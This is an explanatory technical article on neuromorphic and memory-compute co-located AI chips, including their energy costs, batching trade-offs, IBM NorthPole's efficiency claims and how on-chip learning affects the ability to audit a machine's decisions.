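# Neuromorphic and co-located memory-compute hardware for AI: energy use, on-device learning and the auditability of machine decisions

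## What makes a chip brain-like, and what an audit needs

Neuromorphic chips copy one or more traits of the brain. Most run artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, and their makers usually promise that they use far less energy than ordinary processors. Some can also keep learning after installation. Engineers have built these chips since the 1980s, and the designs now vary so much that two chips called neuromorphic may have almost nothing in common. The differences matter to auditors, who have to find out afterwards what a machine did and why, because one brain-like trait may make that harder while another has no effect.

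### Networks, weights and spikes

An artificial neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies every incoming value *x* by the weight *w* of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through some simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

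A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, is one multiplication followed by adding the result to a running sum. MACs make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. A typical language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion MACs for each word or piece of a word it produces.

To train a network, a computer runs it on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, works backwards through the layers to find each weight's share of the error (backpropagation), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Inference means running the trained network to get an answer. After training, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, which is convenient for an auditor because one file holds everything the network has learned.

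Real neurons work differently. As Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, describe it, a neuron rests at about −70 millivolts, and incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it passes a threshold, typically −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a brief pulse, a spike, which travels down its output fibre to other neurons. Below the threshold nothing goes out and the voltage sinks back to rest. A spiking neural network (SNN) imitates this with numbers. In the commonest simple version each unit keeps an internal state *v* and updates it at every time step *t*:

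*v*(*t*) = *λv*(*t*−1) + Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *s*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if a spike has just arrived on connection *i* and 0 if not, and *λ*, a number a little below 1, makes old input fade. When *v* crosses the threshold, the unit sends a spike of its own and resets. So the output depends on what came in earlier as well as on the present input, and anyone who wants to reproduce it needs the internal states along with the weights. (Spiking networks are not alone in this. A chatbot's next word also depends on the stored conversation so far.)

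### Where the numbers live

Nearly all computers follow the von Neumann architecture, in which memory and processor are separate and data travels between them. Akopyan (2024), in *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, traces this layout to EDVAC, a machine of the 1940s. The design is flexible because one processor can run any program that fits in the memory, but it requires constant data movement. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a new chip, compares it to an office where a clerk sits in the middle and has to get up to fetch every sheet from files along the walls. Modha (2023), in *NorthPole*, describes the resulting "von Neumann bottleneck", in which moving data uses energy and the limited width of the path leaves arithmetic circuits idle. The problem is severe for neural networks, because a weight fetched from memory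 may be used for only one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) before the next weight is needed.

How far the weights travel depends on the kind of memory. SRAM holds each bit in a loop of transistors, usually six. It is fast and sits on the same chip as the processor, but it takes up a lot of room. DRAM holds each bit as electric charge behind a single transistor, which makes it far denser and cheaper, but the charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. DRAM normally sits on separate chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM packaged next to the processor and joined to it by thousands of short wires. It is faster than ordinary DRAM but still outside the processor chip.

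The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is the standard machine for neural networks. It was designed to draw images, and it performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once. A large GPU has many gigabytes of HBM but only a small fraction as much SRAM, so the weights of any big model are stored off the chip. Keeping them on the chip instead takes many chips. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) spread a model of 8 billion weights over 84 NorthPole chips.

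### How the word widened

The word "neuromorphic" comes from Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who built analogue circuits modelled on nerve cells in the 1980s. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead pointed out that the current through a transistor rises exponentially with voltage, much as it does through a nerve membrane, and proposed to compute with that physics directly. He expected that keeping data local would cut energy use by a factor of about 100, in digital and analogue circuits alike. Using the physics of the device, instead of switching thousands of transistors for one operation as a digital circuit does, would, he thought, cut it by a further factor of about 10,000. Learning was needed because no two analogue components are quite the same, so a system has to adapt to its own irregularities. Engineers have since stretched "neuromorphic"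 to cover purely digital chips, conventional processors that simulate spiking networks, new memory materials, and even algorithms, as Indiveri (2021) recounts in *Introducing ‘Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering’*.

### Four choices under one label

Recent definitions of neuromorphic hardware tend to group several features together. *A New Era in Computing* (2026), a review of the field, defines neuromorphic systems as ones that join memory to processing, work in parallel and are driven by events. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists close coupling of memory and computation, communication by spikes or events, and local learning among the advantages of such systems. These features often occur together, but a designer can choose each one separately, and it is useful to distinguish four of them when assessing energy use and auditability.

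Co-located hardware puts memory beside the computing circuits (near-memory) or computes inside the memory (in-memory). *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats co-location as the defining property of the field. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a recent shift from near-memory towards in-memory designs.

Event-driven operation means doing work only when a message arrives. A conventional processor largely works through its schedule whether or not the input has changed, while an event-driven core with no incoming spikes has almost nothing to do. Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel, is the standard example. According to *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), its cores exchange messages without a common clock within each time step, then wait for one another before starting the next, so a step lasts longer when there is more to compute.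 Event-driven hardware and spiking networks can each be used without the other. A GPU can simulate a spiking network by updating every unit at every step, and Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes networks whose units compute the same graded values as a conventional network but send a message only when a value changes appreciably.

Analogue computation represents a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage or a current. A digital circuit uses ones and zeros, and the same calculation on the same bits gives the same result every time. The usual analogue design for neural networks is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The device's conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents the weight, and the voltage on a wire represents the input. The current through the device is the voltage multiplied by the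 conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up automatically. The weights stay where they are stored, but conductance is a physical property of a tiny piece of material and can change over time.

The chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported by Guangming Daily, makes use of this drift. It stores a network's weights as conductances in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on its crystal structure, and performs the multiplications and additions in the same array. The conductance drifts after writing, which designers usually consider a defect. Within a certain time window the drift is predictable, and the team used it to carry out part of the calculation. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reported on the same chip. The term "brain-mimicking" is fair to the extent that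 the chip stores and calculates in the same place, as a neuron does. The chip reached its record speed while reconstructing the folded surface of the cortex, but that task has no bearing on how brain-like the circuit is.

On-chip learning changes the weights on the deployed chip, usually using signals available at the connection. One well-known rule strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Such a rule doesn't require backpropagation through all the layers or a data centre. Loihi 2 lets its users program rules of this kind. Intel also supplies tools to train a network elsewhere by backpropagation and load the result, so whether a Loihi 2 chip learns after deployment depends on how someone configures it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) notes that digital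 neuromorphic cores in general can run on pre-trained weights or update them locally.

The table compares an ordinary GPU with three research chips. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) describes the chip in the last row, which has analogue arrays for the multiplications and digital circuits around them.

| Chip | Co-location | Event-driven | Analogue | On-chip learning |
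|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | No | No | No | No (it can train networks, but a deployed one normally runs with fixed weights) |
| IBM NorthPole | Yes, near-memory | No | No | No |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Yes, near-memory | Yes | No | Yes, if switched on |
| 64-core phase-change chip | Yes, in-memory | No | Yes | No |

NorthPole is the most instructive row because IBM presents it as brain-inspired, yet it makes only one of the four choices, keeping memory near compute. The chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory. During inference all the weights stay on the chip and only inputs and outputs cross its edge, whereas a GPU, as DeBole and colleagues point out, keeps moving weights in and out. In other respects NorthPole is very unlike a nervous system. Its arithmetic is digital, and Modha writes that slow analogue neurons suit the brain's organic material but would waste silicon. Training happens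 elsewhere. The cores follow a schedule fixed in advance, and The Next Platform quotes the designers on "data-independent branching", which means that the order of operations does not depend on the data. Only the buffer that queues inputs and outputs is event-driven. In Akopyan's list of the chip's ten design axioms, four are labelled "brain-inspired", including memory near compute but not deterministic control.

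Loihi 2 is the only chip in the table that combines events and learning, but a chip can have one without the other. TrueNorth, an older IBM chip, is digital and communicates by spikes, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* classes it as having no on-chip learning. The same survey lists BrainScaleS-2, which combines analogue and digital circuits and does learn on the chip. These design choices are not fully independent, though. In a crossbar, the device that stores the weight also does the multiplying, so choosing an analogue crossbar also means choosing in-memory computing. Co-location does not itself require analogue circuits. NorthPole, for example, keeps its memory beside the arithmetic and is digital throughout.

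Sources disagree on whether NorthPole is neuromorphic. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it off their chart of the field's progress because neurons are not its basic computing units. Peddie's *Neuromorphic, the other AI processor*, a market analyst's overview, includes it in a group of neuromorphic chips that do not use spike timing. The classification itself matters little, but a claim that "neuromorphic chips" save energy or are hard to inspect has no definite meaning until someone names the trait responsible.

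### What an audit needs

Suppose a warehouse robot with an onboard neural network fails to brake for a worker, and an investigator arrives the next morning. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can examine and act on a machine's decisions, and it consists of five abilities.

The investigator needs a *record* of what the camera delivered, what the network put out, when, and which weights were in force. No chip keeps one unless someone has designed the logging and found room for the data. With a good record, the investigator can attempt a *replay*, which means running the same inputs from the same starting state and getting the same result. Replay distinguishes a fault in the network from a passing disturbance in the hardware. It also allows experiments, such as testing whether the robot would have braked if the worker's jacket had been yellow. To *inspect* the chip is to read off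 its weights and internal states, an operation known as readback.

*Explaining* a decision is harder. An explanation identifies which features of the input led to the output, in terms a person can check, and it should let that person predict what would have changed the outcome. A perfect copy of 8 billion weights does not provide this. Many networks on ordinary GPUs can be fully inspected, yet their behaviour remains largely unexplained. The last ability is to *intervene*, which means stopping the robot, restoring last week's weights, forbidding further learning, or correcting one bad habit and confirming that it stays corrected.

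These abilities partly depend on each other. Replay requires a recorded starting state, which for a spiking network includes the *v* of every unit. Replay makes explanation easier but does not guarantee it. Intervention is more independent of the others. An operator can cut the power to a machine that nobody understands. If nobody can reach the machine, even a flawless log does not change what it does next. Recording, replaying, inspecting and explaining make up transparency, while intervening is control. A device can have plenty of one and very little of the other.

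Writing on the subject does not always separate them. Kudithipudi and colleagues suggest that arranging a neural system in hierarchical levels, as in the visual cortex, gives finer control of large models and makes the processes at each level easier to explain. They expect this but give no measurements to support it. Hierarchy is also not one of the four design choices, and a network on a GPU can have it too.

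Each of the four design choices could help or harm each of the five abilities, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all twenty pairs. Co-location alone should neither help nor harm an explanation much, because moving a weight closer to the arithmetic does not change its value. On-chip learning, however, can change the weights. With learning switched off, a Loihi 2 in the warehouse robot still has the weights it was installed with, and the investigator can compare them with the developer's file. If learning is on, the weights in use when the robot failed to brake may have been overwritten before morning.

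## The energy cost of moving data

A processor uses far more energy to fetch a number from another chip than to multiply two numbers. This difference is the physical reason for co-locating memory and compute. Engineers measure these energies in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

### What a fetch costs

The most quoted figures date from 2014, when Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, compared the energy used by basic operations on chips of roughly the 45-nanometre generation. Patel and Singh (2026) still start from them in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a floating-point operation took a few picojoules. Reading from a small SRAM on the chip used less than a hundredth as much energy as reading from DRAM.

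Those chips are long obsolete, but the gap remains. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models the energy use of Nvidia's A100, a GPU introduced in 2020, from published measurements of its components. One operation in its matrix unit takes 0.70 pJ, and a MAC counts as two operations. The table converts the paper's figures to energy per 16-bit weight.

| Event on an A100 | Energy | Relative to one MAC |
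|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit MAC | 1.4 pJ | 1 |
| Reading a weight from SRAM inside the core | 25 pJ | 18 |
| Reading it from the SRAM cache that all cores share | 75 pJ | 54 |
| Reading it from HBM | 210 pJ | 150 |

A weight from HBM also passes through both kinds of SRAM, so moving it uses at least 310 pJ in total, about 220 times as much as the MAC. If the GPU used the weight for 300 MACs before discarding it, the HBM part would fall to 0.7 pJ per MAC, less than the arithmetic itself. The energy used to move weights, per MAC, therefore depends mainly on how many times a chip uses each weight it fetches.

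Newer memory uses less energy per bit, but estimates of the saving vary with the source and with what each one counts. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026), two Google engineers, give 40 watts for a stack of HBM4 that delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, or about 3 pJ per bit. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, use 3.44 pJ for the previous generation, HBM3E. For HBM4, *MemExplorer* (2026) estimates only 2.2 pJ, while *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) gives 6.2 to 6.7 pJ. The higher figure comes from a model that starts with measurements on real HBM2 chips, so it probably deserves more weight than a bare estimate, although going from HBM2 to HBM4 is a large extrapolation.

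These figures cover only the memory. On the A100, the DRAM accounts for 4.6 of the 13.1 pJ per bit, and moving the bit across the GPU takes the other 8.5. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) divides the full 700 watts of an H100 board, Nvidia's next generation, by its peak memory bandwidth and gets 26.1 pJ per bit. The figure for reading a bit from HBM can therefore range from 2 to 26 pJ depending on what is counted, and a comparison between a GPU and a new chip means little unless both figures count the same components.

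Much of the energy goes into charging and discharging wires, so energy use rises with distance even inside a memory. Adiletta and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute 74% of HBM's energy during long sequential reads to moving data through the stack, 14% to the interface with the outside and 12% to opening the rows of memory cells. According to *LLMET* (2026), a 40-megabyte SRAM in a 7-nanometre process takes about 0.5 pJ per bit, while a 1-gigabyte one takes 2.8 because its wires are longer. DRAM takes 6.6, so a gigabyte of SRAM in one block would keep little more than a twofold advantage. To keep access energy low, a designer has to split the memory into small pieces and give each piece its own arithmetic circuits, as IBM did in NorthPole.

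### Why a chatbot keeps re-reading its weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes all the prompt's tokens together, since they are already available, in a phase engineers call prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model has to finish a pass through all its layers for one token before it can start on the next.

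An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM but only about 84 megabytes of registers and shared cache on the chip, according to *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025). A modest model with 10 billion 8-bit weights occupies 10 gigabytes, more than a hundred times what the chip can hold. Later layers' weights therefore replace the first layer's on the chip, and the GPU must fetch the first layer's again for the next token. At 3.3 terabytes a second, reading all 10 gigabytes takes about 3 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 330 tokens a second, however fast the GPU's arithmetic is.

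Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this cost because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the GPU can leave the rest unread. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models on H100 and newer B200 GPUs. A Qwen 3 model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 model without experts. This is well short of the tenfold saving that the count of active weights suggests.

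The roofline rule puts the bottleneck into a formula:

throughput ≤ min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

*P* is the peak rate of arithmetic, *B* the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched. With 16-bit weights and a single user, each two-byte weight is used for one MAC, which is two operations, so *I* is 1. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second and can therefore do at most 3.35 trillion operations a second on this task. Its peak for 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is unused. Using all of it would require about 295 operations per byte. A prompt of a thousand tokens is well above that, which is why prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and decoding by bandwidth.

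Real machines fall short of the roofline limit. Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model on four H100s with 32 requests at once. Prefill drew 90% of the GPUs' rated power. Decoding drew only 34% and used 32% of the peak memory bandwidth. The GPUs lose time starting many small pieces of work and exchanging results with each other.

Roofline is a rule about speed, but slowness costs energy too. A chip draws static power whenever it is on, whether or not it gets anything done. Karfakis and colleagues write the energy of a computation as

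*E* = Σ *N*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *P*ₛ*T*

where *N*ᵢ counts each kind of event (an operation, or a byte read at some level of memory), *e*ᵢ is its energy, *P*ₛ is the static power and *T* the time. Waiting for weights raises the second term on top of what the fetches add to the first. The two terms can move separately: among the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured, some took the same time to within 10% and differed up to 6.6-fold in energy.

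Each GPU generation makes the imbalance somewhat worse. Ma and Patterson note that 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of theoretical limits, finds that systems built on HBM3E memory level off at about 750 tokens a second per user for a Llama model with 405 billion weights.

### Batching, the cheaper remedy

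Moving memory closer to the processor reduces the energy needed to fetch a weight, while using each weight more often once it has arrived spreads that energy over more operations. Operators of large services take the second approach by collecting requests from many users into a batch, fetching each weight once, and applying it to everyone's current token. With 16-bit weights, the arithmetic intensity is then about equal to the batch size *b*, so a batch of 300 brings an H100 close to its arithmetic limit. Batching is the main alternative to co-location because it needs no new hardware.

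Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

*E*(*b*) = (*mb* + *k*)/*b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *k* is the energy of one step that the whole batch shares, above all the fetching of the weights, and *m* is what every token adds on its own account. Measurements by Chung and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Qwen 3 32B, running ordinary text conversations on one B200, used 0.209 joules per token at batch 128 and 0.151 at batch 512. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

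0.058 = *k*(1/128 − 1/512)

so *k* is about 9.9 joules and *m* about 0.13.

| Batch | Joules per token | Share due to *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 (extrapolated) | 99% |
| 8 | 1.4 (extrapolated) | 90% |
| 32 | 0.44 (extrapolated) | 70% |
| 128 | 0.209 (measured) | 37% |
| 512 | 0.151 (measured) | 13% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of energy a chip could save by never fetching weights. The limit is nearly all of the energy for one user and about an eighth for a service with 512 simultaneous conversations.

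The fitted value of *k* is at least physically plausible, because it falls between two estimates of the energy needed to read the model's weights once. The 32 billion 16-bit weights take up 64 gigabytes. Reading them all would take 6.7 joules at the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit, or 13.4 joules at the 26.1 pJ per bit of a whole H100 board.

Even so, the figure for batch size 1 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Two measurements always fit a formula with two unknowns, so they cannot test it, and the nearer one was taken at batch size 128. "Batch size" here is also the server's maximum setting, which may differ from the number of requests in progress at any instant. Nor is *m* constant, because a GPU's matrix unit works on blocks of fixed size and fills the gaps with zeros when the batch is small. Karfakis and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight Llama on an A100 could issue up to 64 times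 as many matrix operations as it needed, and that the padding used up to a fifth of the energy, excluding static power.

The fit predicts a 13-fold energy saving per token from batch 1 to batch 16, but other measurements show smaller gains. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured a 6.3-fold saving with prompts of 512 tokens and only 1.17-fold with prompts of about 4,000. These runs generated just ten tokens each, and the figures include the energy used to read the prompt. A long prompt already keeps the GPU busy, so batching it with fifteen others saves little. The fit should be more accurate for long answers to short questions. Chung and colleagues report three- to fivefold savings from larger batches over the range they tested.

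One result from Chung and colleagues suggests that weight traffic does not explain all the energy use. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic, which should help most when batches are small. But in all seven comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy, by a median of 30%. They attribute this to the extra steps of converting between number formats and to poor use of the GPU. So part of *k* is overhead and static power, and a co-located chip would save that part only if its designers also eliminated the idle time.

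### What a batch cannot share

All users of a model share its weights, but each has their own conversation. To avoid recomputing the earlier text for every new token, the model stores two lists of numbers (keys and values) for each past token in each layer. This is the KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, for one conversation with 16-bit numbers, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

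A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, with 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so its key-value cache grows by 131 kilobytes per token. The cache takes up 537 megabytes after 4,096 tokens, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. After 128,000 tokens it takes up 17 gigabytes, more than the weights. The GPU must reread the whole cache for each new token, and doubling the batch size doubles the amount of cache to read. Memory bandwidth therefore limits attention, the step that uses the cache, at any batch size.

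Chung and colleagues also gave the Qwen model graduate-level science questions with its reasoning mode on, and its average answer grew from 627 tokens to 7,035. The longer caches filled the B200's memory, so the largest possible batch fell from 512 to 128. Even at equal batches of 128, each token used about 50% more energy, 0.312 joules against 0.209. The energy per answer rose from 95 joules to 2,192. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so their growing use reduces the energy saved by batching.

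Increasing memory capacity can save more energy than moving memory closer to the processor. One H100 could serve GPT OSS 120B only in batches of 64, but two had room for batches of 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a 235-billion-weight model to compare 40 gigabytes of HBM with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a board-mounted memory that uses 1.4 times as much energy per bit. When every user got more than 20 tokens a second, batches had to be small and HBM produced 12 to 15% more tokens per joule. Below that speed, the larger memory allowed larger batches and produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM. Twenty tokens a second is faster than most people read, so for ordinary chat it can be a mistake to use silicon for low-energy access instead of capacity, especially with SRAM, which takes up so much room.

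Larger batches increase latency because each step involves more work, so every user in the batch waits longer for the next token. Adiletta and colleagues argue that fast answers require small batches, sometimes a batch of one, partly because speculative decoding works well only when batches are small. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. This produces several tokens from one reading of the weights, so even a single user gets some of the savings that batching provides. Like batching, speculative decoding is therefore an alternative to co-location for reducing data movement.

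Co-location therefore helps most when there are few requests to batch together or no time to wait for them, as with a single user running a model on a laptop or phone, a service that has to answer at once, or a device in the field. Ma and Patterson reach a similar view about computing inside the memory die. They say that programmers in a data centre would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that hardly communicate. A phone runs a smaller model with shorter texts for one person, which makes the cutting easier and the heat less of a problem. The warehouse robot from the previous section also has to work without a batch, since it cannot wait for other robots' pictures before it decides to brake. Co-location may still help the robot less than it helps a chatbot, because image networks commonly apply the same weight at many places in a picture and so reuse each fetched weight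 even when processing a single picture.

### How much there is to save

An HBM read uses 150 times as much energy as a MAC, which seems to support Mead's hundredfold saving from keeping data local, but the saving for a whole GPU would be much smaller. According to Adiletta and colleagues, reading HBM accounts for 30 to 50% of an H100's energy use at small batch sizes, and moving data across the large chip adds further losses. Eliminating the energy used by HBM reads, and changing nothing else, would at best halve the total.

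Simulations of memory stacked more closely with logic suggest that reducing the energy used by reads achieves little on its own. In *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), memory draws at most 6% of the power during prefill and 33% during decoding. Those shares are probably too low, because the simulation assumes that the logic always runs at maximum power. The proposed design uses 13% less energy per token than one with ordinary HBM, mostly because it finishes sooner and so runs the logic for less time. Karfakis and colleagues simulated DRAM stacked on a chip with the same arithmetic units as an A100. At 250 watts, it generated text 1.85 times as fast as a 400-watt A100 but trained only 1.17 times as fast. Training gains less because it processes many tokens per memory fetch.

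Accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run the networks, draw 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, according to figures cited by Chung and colleagues. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that GPUs typically take over 60% of a server's energy when it runs a language model. If accelerators use 60% of a data centre's energy and a new chip needs a tenth as much, the data centre's consumption falls by 54%. A chip that needed no energy at all would cut it by 60%. The true savings would be somewhat larger, because cooler chips also need less cooling. But even a chip that is a hundred times more efficient cannot cut the electricity bill a hundredfold, because the equipment around it still draws power.

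### The comparison with the brain

The brain runs on about 20 watts and a single H100 draws hundreds, but comparing them on power alone is unfair because it ignores how much work each does. Advocates of neuromorphic chips often make this comparison, and Olin-Ammentorp corrects it in two ways.

One way to compare them is to count words. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp allows two tokens per word for a language model, an assumption that favors the brain. On that basis, the Qwen model at batch 512 needs 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure. Olin-Ammentorp also finds that language models use less energy per word than the brain across 12 models on Nvidia hardware, using an earlier benchmark from Chung's group. This advantage depends on batching. In the rough fit above, the model matches the brain at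 a batch of three or four. At a batch of one, which is how the brain always works, the model would need about 20 joules per word.

The other correction is to count operations. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, and its neurons fire on average 0.7 times a second. Multiplying these figures and dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey Olin-Ammentorp consulted fall below the lower figure, but some chips that calculate with 4- or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the rest of the gap to close within about a decade.

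The brain still has far more storage than AI accelerators. At an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse, it holds 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that the brain's advantage lies much more in its memory and ability to learn continuously than in the energy it uses per operation, and that neuromorphic engineers should stop competing to lower the energy of a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), which the chip industry is already reducing.

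Olin-Ammentorp concedes many of the objections to these figures. A brain that is talking also sees, hears, balances and keeps the body alive, so attributing all its energy use to speech overstates the energy needed per word. Olin-Ammentorp replies that a brain can't switch those functions off. But if the functions that keep a speaker alive count, it is hard to see why the rest of the body doesn't. At 100 watts for the whole person, a word takes 30 joules. The machine figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the data centre and by training. Words also vary in how much thought they take. The 2,192 joules the Qwen model used for a science question would run a brain for less than two minutes, and whether that is a good use of energy depends on whether the answer is right.

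Counting synaptic operations has a different weakness, because it equates one release of chemical messengers at a synapse with one multiplication. This is a crude simplification, as Olin-Ammentorp says, since the release is partly random and its timing matters. The number of synapses is also uncertain by a factor of ten, which makes the result equally uncertain.

That uncertainty also affects the storage estimate, and the figure of 4.7 bits is an estimate of how many distinct strengths a synapse can take, which is not the same as usable memory. Engineers could match the lower storage estimate by combining about 205 of the 288-gigabyte accelerators. At around a kilowatt each, they would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as the brain, and most of their weights would still be stored on separate memory chips beside the processors.

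## Digital chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory

An accelerator that keeps all of a model's weights in SRAM never has to fetch them from separate memory chips, but most language models need many such accelerators. IBM's NorthPole is the best-documented example of this design. IBM's claim that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU appears in papers on AI regulation, but the claim holds only under particular conditions.

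### How NorthPole runs a language model

A NorthPole chip covers about 800 square millimetres and has 22 billion transistors, made in a 12-nanometre process. Its 256 cores form a 16-by-16 grid. Each core has 0.75 megabytes of SRAM next to its arithmetic circuits, for a total of 192 megabytes, and another 32 megabytes buffer input and output. Together the cores read their memories at 13 terabytes a second, about four times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. The H100's HBM is much larger, at 80 gigabytes.

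Developers first train a model on GPUs, then round its weights to 8, 4 or 2 bits and train it a little more to recover the accuracy lost in rounding. For Granite-3.3-8B, an open IBM model with 8 billion weights, the extra training took DeBole and colleagues up to two weeks on eight H100s. The rounded model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original. A host computer loads the weights at start-up, and after that only inputs and outputs move on or off the chip.

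A language model is a stack of similar layers, so engineers can divide the layers among several chips. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a model with 3 billion weights and 14 layers on 16 plug-in cards, each carrying one chip. Each of the 14 layers had its own card, and the output layer took the other two. A token enters the first card as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each card transforms the list and passes it on. So little data moves between cards that a server's ordinary expansion slots can carry it.

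Based on the model's published dimensions, one layer and its key-value caches (the stored record of each conversation) fill 168 of a card's 192 megabytes. The layer has about 218 million weights, which take up 109 megabytes at 4 bits each. The caches, also at 4 bits, take up another 59 megabytes for the 28 users the machine served, each with up to 2,048 tokens of text. With 8-bit caches, the total would be 226 megabytes, which would not fit.

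A user's next token cannot start until the previous one has passed through every card, which takes about a millisecond, so a single user would leave nearly all the cards idle. The IBM team divided the 28 users into 14 pairs and sent the pairs through one behind another, so that each card worked on a different pair. In total, the machine produced 28,356 tokens a second. NorthPole also needs many users, but it spreads them along a row of chips, while a GPU handles them all at once on one chip.

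### The price in capacity

DeBole and colleagues list how many cards each of four models needs. The last two columns of the table follow from the 224 megabytes of memory on each chip and from storing weights at 4 bits.

| Model | Cards | Servers | On-chip memory | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, 3 billion weights | 16 | 1 | 3.6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Granite, 8 billion | 84 | 6 | 18.8 GB | 4 GB |
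| gpt-oss-20b | 104 | 7 | 23.3 GB | 10 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 440 | 28 | 98.6 GB | 60 GB |

Only the two Granite models have performance figures. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the table gives only a planned layout. 440 cards is a large number given that Chung and colleagues served gpt-oss-120b from a single H100, in batches of 64. Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, so a GPU can leave most of their weights unread for any one token, but on NorthPole every expert takes up on-chip memory whether or not the current token needs it.

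Conversations take up the same limited on-chip memory as the weights. On 84 cards, the 8-billion-weight model can serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 users with 4,096 each, about 57,000 tokens in total either way. A 100,000-token conversation, like those coding agents now produce, would not fit.

### The 72.7-fold claim

Appuswamy and colleagues also ran their 3-billion-weight model on four kinds of GPU and published the results for several batch sizes. NorthPole generated 42.19 tokens per second per watt, with each user receiving a token every 0.99 milliseconds. The table compares four of the GPU results with that figure. The L4 is a small 72-watt GPU designed for inference.

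| GPU and batch size | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, batch 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 | 72.7× |
| H100, batch 16 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 8.8× |
| A100, batch 64 | 20.06 | 7.98 | 5.3× |
| L4, batch 64 | 46.34 | 19.18 | 2.2× |

The best-known figure, in the top row, compares 16 NorthPole cards serving 28 people with an H100 serving one. IBM's paper discloses that this is the comparison "at the lowest GPU latency". It is fair for a customer who needs answers that fast, because the H100 slows down when it batches requests. But the L4 is fast enough for people reading a chatbot's answers, giving each of them about 22 tokens a second, and NorthPole's lead over it is 2.2-fold.

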